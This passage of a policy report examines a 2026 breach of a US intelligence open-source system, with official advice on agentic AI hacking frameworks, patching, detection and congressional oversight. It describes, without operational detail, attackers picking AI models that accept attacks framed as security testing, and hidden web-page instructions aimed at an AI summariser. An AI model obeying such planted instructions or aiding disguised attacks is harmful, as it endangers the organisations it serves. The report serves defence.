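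Investigators could link two of the breaches by finding the same rented server, stolen login or custom code in both. The server SpyCloud studied might provide such evidence if it held files from more than one agency, but no one has publicly reported that it did.

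## Official warnings about AI hacking tools and the defences they recommend

The hacked agencies disclosed little about their breaches, but officials published a good deal of advice about the kind of tool hackers had reportedly used. The FBI warned about Artex 11 days before the breach of the spy agencies' system became public, and CISA issued a broader alert six days afterwards.

### How an agentic offensive framework works

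An agentic offensive framework connects a language model to ordinary hacking software. A person types a goal in plain language, such as breaking into a particular company's network. The framework turns the goal into commands, AI agents with different specialities run them, and the results determine what the agents try next. Artex, one such framework, needs little human involvement after the first instruction, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

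Hackers have used automated tools for decades, but an ordinary scanner runs a fixed list of checks and leaves a person to read the results. An AI agent can change a failed request and try again within seconds, and it can immediately use any password it finds. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes both behaviours as signs of an attack by an AI agent.

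Artex does not include a language model, so users have to connect it to one. The FBI said that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable, fairly cheap and seem not to refuse requests presented as security testing. This limits what AI companies can do, because a company can close an attacker's account but cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

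People still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the attack, but software does more and more of the rest, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026).

### Faster attacks by familiar methods

The central judgement in CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is that these tools let hackers work faster, attack more organisations and try more ways into each one, but do not change the techniques hackers use or the flaws they target.

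Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) supports this. It describes hacking groups using Artex to speed up work they were already doing, such as mapping networks, attacking passwords and exploiting flaws in web applications. (Two of the groups have names that Microsoft reserves for North Korean hackers, so state-backed use of Artex is not confined to China.)

Attackers can do a lot of damage just by attacking more organisations, even if their methods don't improve. Suppose a small team can attack five organisations a week and gets into one in 50. It will break into one every ten weeks on average. If software lets the team attack 500 a week with the same success rate, it will break into about ten every week.

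The best-known figure for attack speed comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks* (2026). In some attacks, Storm-0940, the China-linked group, took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems, which gives an attacker an administrator's powers, such as creating accounts or turning off security software.

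The FBI gave the same three-hour figure three weeks later, but it probably did not reach it independently. It cited one source for both the figure and the break-in at the software company ConnectWise, which was part of Storm-0940's campaign. Greig wrote that Canadian officials had dealt with such incidents themselves, a stronger claim than their bulletin makes. The figure describes some of the attacks, not the typical one.

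Even so, three hours is little time for a defender. If an attack starts at 10 p.m., the intruder could have administrator access by 1 a.m., seven hours before the day shift arrives. The ConnectWise break-in gave the hackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, so one slow response can affect many other organisations.

### The warnings in order

Canada's bulletin came out on 25 October, four days after Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described Storm-0940's attacks. The Canadians thought the reusable tool mattered more than the group that had used it, because other hackers could use it too.

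The FBI followed with a notice on 13 November. By then hackers had used Artex to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI warned that Artex was especially good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main website, such as supplier portals and old applications.

On 21 November, Canada issued a second warning, this time about the whole class of tools. Servers running Artex had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months, though the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security stressed that this did not mean anyone had got in. The centre also counted the servers and other equipment behind such tools worldwide. Artex accounted for about 46%, CyberStrikeAI for 28% and PentAGI for 14%, so defences that recognise only Artex would miss more than half of that equipment.

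CISA dated its alert 30 November and sent it to subscribers the next morning. CISA gave no figure for the "numerous" incidents it had handled and did not mention the breach at the CIA and ODNI. The alert was part of the government's response to the wider run of attacks, and its timing alone does not connect it to that breach.

The Canadians contributed to CISA's alert, which also linked to an alert by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The British title, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is a fair summary of all three governments' advice.

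In an update on 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI against government and law enforcement, among others, since at least October. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the agencies or the culprits and announced no arrests.

### Reducing exposure

CISA's first group of measures is meant to keep hackers out, or at least confine them to a small part of the network.

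**Taking systems off the internet** prevents hackers from attacking them directly. Organisations can no longer count on hackers overlooking obscure systems. A human team might decide that a supplier portal isn't worth an afternoon's work, but an AI agent can check it in minutes.

**Installing security updates promptly** closes known flaws. The more attackers look for a flaw, the sooner one of them is likely to find it.

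CISA recommends **logins that resist phishing**. These require a second proof of identity that a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical key that works only with the genuine site, so a stolen or guessed password is not enough to log in. This protection matters more when software can try passwords at thousands of organisations.

**Limiting what each account can do** limits the damage if a hacker takes one over. A hacker whose stolen account can read only one folder can't go further without finding another way. A fast attacker uses each password as soon as they get it, so there may be no time to remove excessive permissions after the break-in.

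**Dividing the network** with internal barriers stops an intruder in one part from reaching the rest. The barriers work at any hour, no matter how fast the attacker moves.

Many of the accounts that programs use to connect to each other have passwords or keys that never expire, and hackers who steal one can blend in with normal activity. The FBI also recommends replacing these passwords and keys with credentials that expire quickly and permit only one task.

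### Detecting automated intrusions

CISA's second group of measures is for attacks that get past those defences. The agency wants organisations to copy their logs, the records of what happened on each computer, to a separate system that they monitor and protect. The copies survive if an intruder with an administrator's powers deletes the logs on a hacked machine, which an AI agent can do as part of the attack.

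CISA also recommends looking for sudden bursts of activity, security software that has stopped working, and unusual outgoing traffic. Bursts are a promising sign because Artex makes many requests in a short time, which few employees would do.

That advantage may not last, because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects AI-enabled attacks to become more targeted and harder to detect as the technology improves. Some clues are already easy to remove. Artex sometimes leaves its name in a victim's logs, but the FBI warned that attackers can change the text that identifies their software.

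### Rehearsing the response

The third group of measures covers what people do once they notice an intruder. CISA advises organisations to write and practise a plan for attacks of this kind, decide in advance who may disconnect a system, and approve and test the steps that person will take.

Getting permission can take longer than the technical work. Someone on the night shift may notice an intruder within ten minutes, then spend two hours trying to reach a manager who can approve shutting down a payment system. That delay hardly mattered when a hacker needed two weeks to reach anything valuable, but it uses up most of the time available when a hacker needs three hours.

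CISA also wants teams to practise preserving evidence, including the contents of a computer's memory, which disappear when the computer is turned off. A team that shuts everything down too quickly may stop the attack but destroy the best record of what the intruder did. Investigators would then find it harder to establish what the intruder copied, which is still unknown in the spy agencies' case.

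The FBI went further than CISA, recommending that software automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. This saves time but will sometimes cut off a legitimate user, so it makes much more sense for an office laptop than for a hospital ventilator.

### Example: a system for open-source intelligence

Some of these measures are harder to apply to a system that has to stay connected to the internet. Officials have not described how the breached system works, but a similar one might have three parts. A collector would fetch web pages, a database would store those pages along with purchased data and analysts' past searches, and a search page would let analysts use the database.

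| Measure | Does it fit? | How the agencies could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce internet exposure | Partly | Let the collector visit websites, but accept analysts' logins only from agency networks |
| Install updates promptly | Yes | Pause the collector during updates, since a short delay in the news is usually harmless |
| Phishing-resistant logins | Yes, for analysts | Give programs short-lived credentials instead |
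| Limit each account | Partly | Allow broad searches but restrict bulk copying |
| Divide the network | Yes | Keep the collector away from purchased data and past searches |
| Watch outgoing traffic | Badly, for the collector | Apply strict rules to the database |
| Disconnect suspicious machines automatically | Yes | Start with the database, where the sensitive material is |

Limiting what each account can access conflicts with the system's purpose. An analyst may need to compare shipping records, satellite images and local news to notice that a port is busier than usual, and would miss this with access to only one of them. But hardly any analyst needs to download a whole data set or read colleagues' searches, so the agencies could block both without much harm to the work.

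Monitoring outgoing traffic is an even worse fit for the collector, whose job is to contact thousands of unfamiliar websites. An alarm for unusual connections would go off all day, and staff would soon ignore it. The database has no reason to contact a foreign website. Separating the two on the network would therefore make monitoring useful as well as contain the intruder, because even a single connection from the database to an unknown address would justify an urgent response.

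If the agencies use AI to summarise what they collect, a further risk is that a hostile government could publish a web page containing hidden instructions for the AI to follow. The FBI advises that a system that reads untrusted material should not be able to make payments, modify records or change settings without a person's approval. Requiring approval for every summary would make the tool pointless. A reasonable compromise would be to let it add new summaries without approval but not alter or delete anything already in the database.

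These measures would protect the analysts' searches better than they would protect the web pages, which is the right priority if Bernstein is correct about what an adversary would want. Nobody has published how the hackers got into the real system, so it is impossible to tell which measures would have stopped the breach.

### Is familiar advice too slow?

Most of CISA's list would have been familiar ten years ago. A critic could object that organisations already struggled to follow it when attacks took weeks and have little hope of doing so when attacks take hours. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security partly concedes this, warning that organisations may soon have only minutes to make decisions they once had time to discuss.

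CISA says AI hacking tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, so closing those weaknesses still works. According to Geller's (2026) summary in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, the necessary protections have not changed but have become more urgent.

The FBI's notice provides some evidence for this. It reports that ordinary security software blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a network. Attackers had also looked for machines that lacked a particular security program, which suggests that the program made a difference.

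The objection is right about measures that depend on someone reacting, because a fast attacker may finish before a person has read an alert, understood it and asked for permission. It is much weaker against measures that are in place before the attack. Speed does not help an attacker get past a login that requires a physical key, or directly reach a server that is no longer connected to the internet.

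CISA's claim that the tools do not change which flaws hackers exploit may also be too strong. Greig reported that, according to Amazon, Chinese hackers used Cairn, another of these tools, to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. Organisations cannot install an update for a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. If such discoveries become common, updates will protect less, and organisations will have to rely more on dividing their networks and limiting accounts.

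*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests three additions to the usual defences: decoy systems that attract AI attackers and reveal how they behave, AI that sorts security alerts, and an exchange through which AI and cloud companies could share signs of attacks. Decoys suit the problem well because employees have no reason to open one, so anyone who does is suspicious, and an agent that tries everything is likely to try the decoy too. The exchange would help less against attackers who run downloaded models on their own machines.

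These ideas would mostly add to the basic measures. A decoy, for example, can reveal an intruder but does not fix the weak password that let the intruder in.

### Orders and deadlines

CISA's alert is only advice, but it refers readers to an order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04 of June 2026, as a guide to which flaws to fix first.

The directive ranks security updates by risk, while CISA's earlier orders used simpler rules. In 2019 CISA gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-connected systems and 30 days for the next most serious. In 2021 it began a list of flaws that hackers were known to be exploiting, normally with a two-week deadline for newer ones. A severity score measures how much damage a flaw could do, but risk also depends on how likely someone is to exploit it, so a moderate flaw that hackers use every day can be more urgent than a severe one that nobody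 knows how to exploit.

In October CISA ordered civilian agencies to fix the PHP flaws. They were an obvious priority by either standard.

A simple model shows why deadlines that once seemed reasonable may now be too long. If successful attacks on a flaw arrive at random, the chance that a system suffers at least one before staff fix it is:

chance = 1 − e^(−days until fixed ÷ average days between attacks)

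Here e is about 2.718. The figures below are illustrative.

| Average time between attacks | Fixed after 14 days | Fixed after 3 days | Fixed after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 days | 75% | 26% | 10% |

If attacks become ten times as frequent, a two-week deadline for fixing a flaw goes from fairly safe to very dangerous. An agency would have to fix the flaw in about a day and a half to keep its risk at the original 13%.

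A ranked list of updates also leaves out weaknesses that no update can fix, such as an old account, a weak password or a carelessly stored key. Each may look trivial, but together they could give a hacker control of a network. The FBI warned that AI-enabled attacks link several minor mistakes in this way, and advised organisations to start with weaknesses that lie on a path to something important.

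Directive 26-04 would not have covered the spy agencies' system if it was a national security system, but Trump's June executive order on AI would have. The order called for agencies to strengthen national security systems within 30 days and for CISA to issue new binding directives, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The law firm wrote about the order on 4 June, so the 30 days ended by early July, more than four months before the breach became public. The agencies have not disclosed whether they had done this work on the open-source system.

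### The cost of hurried updates

Installing updates faster has its own risks. Clayton blamed the NSA's outage on software that staff had patched in a hurry. If he was right, this defensive measure caused more visible disruption at the NSA than the hackers did at the CIA.

In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (30 November 2026), officials warned that they might take public web pages and services offline while they installed security updates. A planned closure inconveniences the public but is easier to manage than an unexpected failure. CISA similarly advises organisations to consider disconnecting a system they cannot update quickly.

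The same illustrative model can help an agency decide whether to delay an update for testing. Suppose it can install the update after one day, with a 5% chance of causing an outage, or avoid that risk by testing for two more days. If successful attacks come every 100 days on average, the extra testing raises the chance of a break-in by about two percentage points, so the delay is probably worthwhile. If they come every ten days, it raises the chance by about 16 points, and the agency should skip the extra testing unless an outage would be far worse than a break-in.

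An outage caused by a faulty update might be worse than a breach for air traffic control. For a database of news articles and purchased records, an outage of a few hours is usually a nuisance, while the theft of a search history can't be undone. An agency can also install the update on a few machines first and continue if they restart normally, which catches many failures without delaying the update for days on every machine.

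### Other measures the White House cited

On 25 November, the day after the breach became public, a White House official told Townhall, a conservative news site, that the White House was hiring more cyber experts and reorganising the work through the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council (Arcand, 2026, *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts*). The official said that CISA would lift limits on hiring, and that the next week the Justice Department and the FBI would announce a follow-up to Operation Winter SHIELD.

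By April 2026, Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's Cyber Division, had already announced Operation Winter SHIELD on the FBI's podcast, *Ahead of the Threat*. The campaign publicised the ten most common ways the FBI saw hackers get into companies.

The follow-up, called Countershift, began on 30 November and runs until 1 March. According to *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026), it offers organisations help with six problems, including stopping automated break-ins with AI, protecting the credentials that programs use, and continuing to operate during an attack. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, with expertise from CISA and the NSA.

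The table separates orders from advice and puts the main American measures in order.

| Measure | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Winter SHIELD | By April 2026 | Advice |
| Executive order on AI and cyber defence | By 4 June | Order to federal agencies |
| Directive 26-04 | June | Order to civilian agencies |
| Trump's memorandum on national security systems | 12 June | Order to agencies that own or run them |
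| FBI notice on Artex | 13 November | Advice |
| White House modernisation effort | 25 November | Announcement |
| CISA alert on AI hacking tools | 30 November | Advice |
| Countershift | 30 November | Help and advice |
| FBI update on AI attacks | 5 December | Advice |

The orders in the table all predate the public disclosure of the breach. The White House published its modernisation effort as a press release, not an executive order. But orders about national security systems are often secret, so the NSA's director could have ordered the spy agencies to make changes without the public hearing about it.

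Officials were already describing Countershift as a follow-up one day after news of the breach came out, so it cannot have been a wholly new idea prompted by the breach. Countershift is for businesses, utilities, police departments and local governments. A county that runs its own water system could benefit a good deal from it, but the programme does not cover the CIA's own computers.

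## How Congress reacted

The administration could take these measures without a vote in Congress, but several laws set out what an agency must tell lawmakers after a breach.

By early December, no member of either party appears to have published a letter, requested a briefing or scheduled a hearing solely about the breach of the open-source intelligence system. Lawmakers often commented on the outages, the cuts at CISA and Trump's nominees. But agencies usually tell Congress about breaches in private, so the lack of public action is weak evidence of what the committees knew.

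### What agencies must tell Congress

Under section 3554 of title 44, part of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, an agency must notify Congress of a "major incident" within seven days of having a "reasonable basis to conclude" that one has occurred. The notice goes to the homeland security committees of both chambers, several other committees that deal with government and technology, and the committees that authorise and fund the agency. The CIA would therefore have to notify lawmakers who do not normally oversee it.

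The reporting deadline runs from when the agency determines how serious an incident is, not from when the break-in occurs. An agency that reasonably takes three weeks to make that determination still has another week to report the incident.

Congress left OMB to define a "major" incident. OMB's recent guidance uses much the same test of demonstrable harm that PPD-41 applies to a significant incident. An incident also counts as major if outsiders get unauthorised access to personal information about at least 100,000 people.

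Officials have not disclosed whether they judged this breach to be major. They described the exposure as limited, with nothing classified, which suggests that they may not have. The numerical test leaves them less room for judgement. A single purchased file of phone locations could easily cover more than 100,000 people. Even without names, the file might still count as personal data, because OMB's definition includes data that someone can combine with other data to identify a person. But it is not publicly known whether the system held such a file or whether the hackers reached it.

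The agencies might also have argued that the rule did not apply. The exception for national security systems limits the powers of OMB and the secretary of homeland security but does not cancel an agency's duty to notify Congress. However, OMB has generally not applied its yearly guidance to those systems, so its definition of "major" does not fit them well.

The intelligence committees have a broader claim to information under the National Security Act of 1947. Section 3091 of title 50 requires the president to ensure the committees are "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Section 3092 puts a similar duty on the DNI and the heads of the spy agencies, including for any "significant intelligence failure". They must report such a failure in writing, with the relevant facts and an explanation of why it matters.

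Neither section mentions computer breaches, and a break-in is a security failure rather than an intelligence failure such as not foreseeing an invasion. An agency could therefore argue that it did not have to report a small breach. It would gain little from this argument, because section 3092 also requires it to provide information about intelligence activities when either committee asks. Agencies can take care to protect especially sensitive sources and methods, but that is a weak reason to withhold basic facts about an unclassified system.

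| Rule | What triggers it | Who must receive the information | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day rule (44 U.S.C. 3554) | A major incident | Homeland security and other committees | 7 days after the agency has reason to conclude it was major |
| Data-breach notice under the 2014 law | A data breach | For a spy agency, the "appropriate committees" | 30 days after discovery |
| Duty to inform (50 U.S.C. 3091 and 3092) | Intelligence activities, including significant failures | The two intelligence committees | No fixed number of days |

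If the agencies had reason to conclude by 24 November that the breach was major, their notice was due by 1 December. The 30-day deadline would fall on 24 December, or a few days earlier if they discovered the breach in the week before 24 November. These rules do not require the agencies or the committees to announce a notice, and neither has announced one.

### The hearing of 18 November

Six days before news of the breach, Clayton testified before the House Homeland Security Committee with Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia. This was the committee's annual hearing on threats to the country, not one called because of the outages, but *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages* (Lonsdorf, 2026) reported that the technology problems dominated it.

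Clayton accepted that the timing of the failures raised fair questions. He said they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony on cyber outages* (2026). He qualified this with "based on what we know today". Mullin said he was "98% confident" that no adversary was responsible, without explaining how he reached the figure.

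DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* that the officials tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching. Lawmakers also heard a more specific account from Wall Street and NSA sources, who described a rush to fix flaws found by AI, according to a Washington Sun report relayed by Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. A congressional official said that organisations were installing more patches at once "than the system was designed for". Tangermann's headline goes too far, since the sources blamed updates that people had installed in a hurry, not a malfunctioning AI system.

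Members also asked about many other subjects. The hearing gave Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, a chance to confront a cabinet member, and they repeatedly pressed Mullin on the training of immigration officers. He also had to defend flying to a college football game in Louisiana while the nationwide grounding of flights still had passengers stranded. He said that cancelling the trip might have suggested that officials did not trust the airspace they had just reopened.

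Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, told Mullin to answer letters asking for the department's files before Democrats began their investigations in January. Mullin used his opening statement to defend the response to the grounding, saying controllers had landed more than 4,000 planes without an incident (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

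The breach of the spy agencies' system does not contradict Clayton's testimony, which was about outages. Fox News' sources said hackers struck the CIA, ODNI and the FBI on the same day, and other sources dated the FBI attack to 19 November. If both accounts are right, the hackers broke into the agencies of two of the three witnesses a day after the hearing, so Clayton could not have told the committee about it. If the hackers got in earlier, someone at ODNI might already have known, but no public evidence suggests that Clayton did.

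The witnesses' reassurances that day left out an outage at the Agriculture Department that did follow a break-in. This omission is harder to excuse because the department's staff already knew about the break-in. The three witnesses may not have known, since an incident at a farm agency would not necessarily reach the DNI within two days. But Congress hears from the DNI, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security together partly so that it can ask about the whole government at once.

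### What lawmakers said after 24 November

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee and co-chair of the Senate's cybersecurity caucus, was the lawmaker most likely to speak about the breach. He had commented on the outages several times. In his 17 November statement, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026), he said he understood why Americans were concerned.

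Two days later, Warner told a Richmond television station that there was no evidence of an AI-generated attack. He also said that AI was behind a surge in vulnerabilities and called for federal regulation, according to Cameron Thompson (2026), in *Warner on recent tech outages*. These remarks were not about the spy agencies' system.

On 24 November, hours before the news of the breach, Sabin quoted Warner as saying "The truth is, this is not going to stop". He was talking about how even the largest technology companies were struggling to keep up with newly found flaws, though the remark could easily be mistaken for a reaction to the breach.

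Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, and Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, do not appear to have made public statements about the breach either, nor do the Republicans on the two committees. Wyden is often quick to criticise the spy agencies over computer security, but at the time he was busy opposing LoSapio.

There are innocent explanations for this. The CIA had not confirmed the breach on the record. Members who had received a classified briefing could not safely discuss it, even to confirm the news reports, and others might have preferred to wait. Thanksgiving fell two days after the story broke, and the FBI's crime database and FinCEN were also competing for attention.

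Closed briefings are also normal for the intelligence committees. A committee could have asked ODNI for a full account on the afternoon of 24 November and received it that week without a public trace. It is just as possible that no one asked. An outsider cannot know which happened without a statement from a member or an agency.

Members did not ask questions in public, though secrecy only kept them from discussing what they had learned. A senator can publish a letter asking when the agencies found the hackers, or whether they met the seven-day deadline, without revealing anything classified. Such a letter would at least have pressured the agencies to answer.

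### The request for a briefing in July

The House Homeland Security Committee had responded similarly to another breach a few months earlier. In early July, it asked for a briefing after hackers got into an unclassified Department of Homeland Security network used to help support World Cup matches around the country (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House committee wants details on DHS network hack*). A senator had disclosed the intrusion the week before.

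Both breaches involved unclassified systems, and in both cases the public learned of the breach from someone other than the agency. The committee's request was public by 7 July, at most about nine days after the senator spoke, despite the Independence Day holiday. No comparable request had appeared eleven days after the breach of the spy agencies' system became public, so the Thanksgiving holiday explains at most part of the delay.

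Jurisdiction is probably a better explanation. The Department of Homeland Security answers to the homeland security committees, which do much of their work in public, while the CIA and ODNI answer mainly to the intelligence committees, which do little of theirs in public. The July intrusion also affected a network that supported crowded football matches, which gives members of Congress an obvious reason to ask about it in front of voters. The importance of a list of analysts' searches is harder to explain to voters.

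A public request lets outsiders see that someone has asked, and a reporter can ask a month later whether the committee got a reply. The answer may not be public, though, since the department could have briefed the committee behind closed doors.

### Should CISA have more staff?

Most lawmakers who sought changes that autumn wanted to change CISA. The two Democrats in line to lead the homeland security committees had set out their plans the day after the election, in statements to Starks for *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (2026). Maggie Hassan accused the administration of "gutting CISA" and wanted to reverse the cuts. Bennie Thompson wanted to speed up hiring, extend a cybersecurity grant programme for state and local governments, and give more help to poorly funded sectors, especially water.

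Thompson also wanted to restore a channel for officials and companies in different industries to plan together. The administration had shut down the advisory council that had provided one, and its replacement was not yet running. He justified all these proposals by arguing that AI will make organisations face the consequences of postponed security work sooner.

The administration had made the opposite case in January, when Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, defended the layoffs to the House committee. He said the agency needed a "more capable and skilled" workforce, not a larger one, and that "we have the staff that we need", according to Utility Dive. He promised to hire for critical roles while controlling costs.

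Democrats questioned CISA's acting chief about staffing cuts and a report that he had failed a polygraph exam, according to Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA’s acting chief over major staffing cuts* (2026). The Republican majority's account of the hearing, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), was friendlier and emphasised his willingness to work with Congress on CISA's core mission.

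Gottumukkala's general point is reasonable, since a few good investigators can accomplish more than a large office of inexperienced ones. But the buyouts and layoffs did not obviously remove the least useful people, and good employees often find it easiest to leave. The administration has since undercut his claim about staffing by planning at least 600 more hires. By November both parties wanted CISA to hire and mainly disagreed about how many people it needed and what those people should do.

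The cost is modest by federal standards. If each new employee costs $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is only an assumption, 600 of them would cost:

600 × $200,000 = $120 million

That is about 4% of an annual budget of roughly $3 billion. The White House's proposed cut of hundreds of millions of dollars would more than cancel it out, so if Congress wants the hires, it would also have to reject much of the cut.

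James Lankford, the Oklahoma Republican, focused on CISA's priorities. He wants it to help other agencies buy technology as well as find and patch flaws. The advice on buying may be the most useful part, because an agency that buys badly designed software will be patching it for years. One expert team can also advise many departments at once, which should appeal to someone wary of a bigger CISA. Lankford's priorities are compatible with Hassan's and Thompson's plans, and a compromise might well combine them with the funding in those plans.

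### Bills with a deadline in December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire on 11 December. It protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical information about attacks with the government or each other. If a security company discovers the internet address of a server that is running Artex against federal agencies, it can report the address without the law, but its lawyers may take longer to agree. A delay of a few hours matters when an attack takes three hours.

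Members of both parties and many businesses wanted a long-term renewal. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, was the biggest obstacle. He has argued that CISA helped to suppress lawful speech online, and has wanted any renewal to include protections against that. He objects to the agency more than to the sharing of internet addresses, but as chairman he can hold up the renewal to get concessions on the agency. Michael Garcia, a former government cyber official, told Starks that Republican leaders might overrule Paul by attaching the renewal to a spending bill or the annual defence bill.

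Funding for the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA, was due to run out on the same day. Congress could pass a temporary measure that extended both. Disputes over immigration enforcement, which the department also carries out, had made its funding harder to agree on in the past, so CISA's budget partly depended on the immigration debate.

The Senate's version of the defence bill also contained two notable cyber provisions, according to Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. One was a "very broad" authorisation for contractors to own and run offensive cyber operations. The case for it is that private companies can hire and build tools faster than the government, but officials may find it harder to control contractors, and a foreign government may treat a contractor's mistake as an American attack. US officials face the same problem when they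 try to work out whether a Chinese contractor was acting on orders.

The other provision would require every AI product sold to the Pentagon to come with an AI bill of materials, a list of its components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the buyer could check the list instead of asking every supplier. The list would not show whether a component is safe, and suppliers would have to update it whenever their products change, which could be a burden for small companies. But it could speed up repairs, because finding out which systems contain a flaw is often the slowest part of fixing it.

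Sen. Mark Warner wanted a separate law to make companies disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026). Customers can protect themselves only from flaws they know about. But attackers can read disclosures too, so such a law would probably have to give companies time to prepare a fix before telling the public.

All of these proposals predate the news of the breach, and most have little to do with it, as the next table shows.

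| Proposal | Known by | Would it help protect the spy agencies' system? |
|---|---|---|
| More staff and money for CISA | 4 November | Only indirectly, unless CISA has authority over the system |
| Renewing the information-sharing law | 4 November | Indirectly, through earlier warnings from companies |
| Offensive operations by contractors | 4 November | Hardly, except by disrupting attackers |
| AI bill of materials | 4 November | Only for AI products that the Pentagon bought, perhaps through the NGA |
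| Disclosure of AI vulnerabilities | 19 November | Only if the system used an affected product |
| Lankford's priorities for CISA | 24 November, before the breach became public | Only if CISA has authority or the agencies ask for help |

### What the election changes

Democrats won control of the House and Senate on 3 November and take over on 3 January 2027. The majority party chooses each committee's chair, who largely decides which hearings to hold and which witnesses to call. Four committees matter most for the breach.

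| Committee | Relevant agencies | Chair in 2026 | Likely chair in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate intelligence | CIA, ODNI, NGA, NSA | Tom Cotton (Republican) | Mark Warner |
| House intelligence | CIA, ODNI, NGA, NSA | Rick Crawford (Republican) | Probably Jim Himes |
| Senate homeland security | CISA | Rand Paul (Republican) | Maggie Hassan |
| House homeland security | CISA | Andrew Garbarino (Republican) | Bennie Thompson |

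Control of the committees also brings the power to subpoena, or legally demand, documents or testimony, as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. When Thompson told Mullin in November to answer his letters, Mullin could ignore him without much risk. From January, the same request can come with a subpoena.

Thompson has said that House Democrats will investigate how the administration has used the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Democrats’ midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senate Democrats will also run the confirmation hearings for security officials, including any that Davies or a CISA nominee still needs.

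The change may also affect companies. The law firm WilmerHale expects several committees to investigate the same issue at once, and in *After the Election* (2026) it advised businesses to prepare before January. Law firms can gain business from such warnings, but overlapping inquiries seem likely here. If a contractor ran the open-source system, the intelligence committees could ask it how the hackers got in, and the homeland security committees could ask what it told CISA.

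The new Democratic majority's power will still be limited. Agencies can resist subpoenas, and court cases over them can take months or years. The Justice Department usually objects to giving Congress files from an open investigation, and Patel cited the open investigation when he declined to answer reporters. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass Congress, so Democrats will have more power to investigate the breach than to pass laws in response to it.

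As chairman, Warner will control the committee's schedule, including its annual hearing on worldwide threats. The DNI testifies partly in public at that hearing, which is usually held in February or March. Unless someone calls a hearing sooner, it may be a senator's first chance to ask Clayton on camera what the hackers took from a system his own office used. Warner will gain less new information than the promotion suggests, because as vice chairman he already receives much the same briefings as the Republican chairman.

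Garcia joked about Paul possibly leaving the homeland security committee: "let a thousand cyber bills flourish". Paul will probably at least give up the leading role to Lankford. Hassan would then negotiate with Lankford, who already has a list of things he wants CISA to do. Paul could still delay cybersecurity bills, since any senator, even one who chairs no committee, can object to passing a bill quickly.
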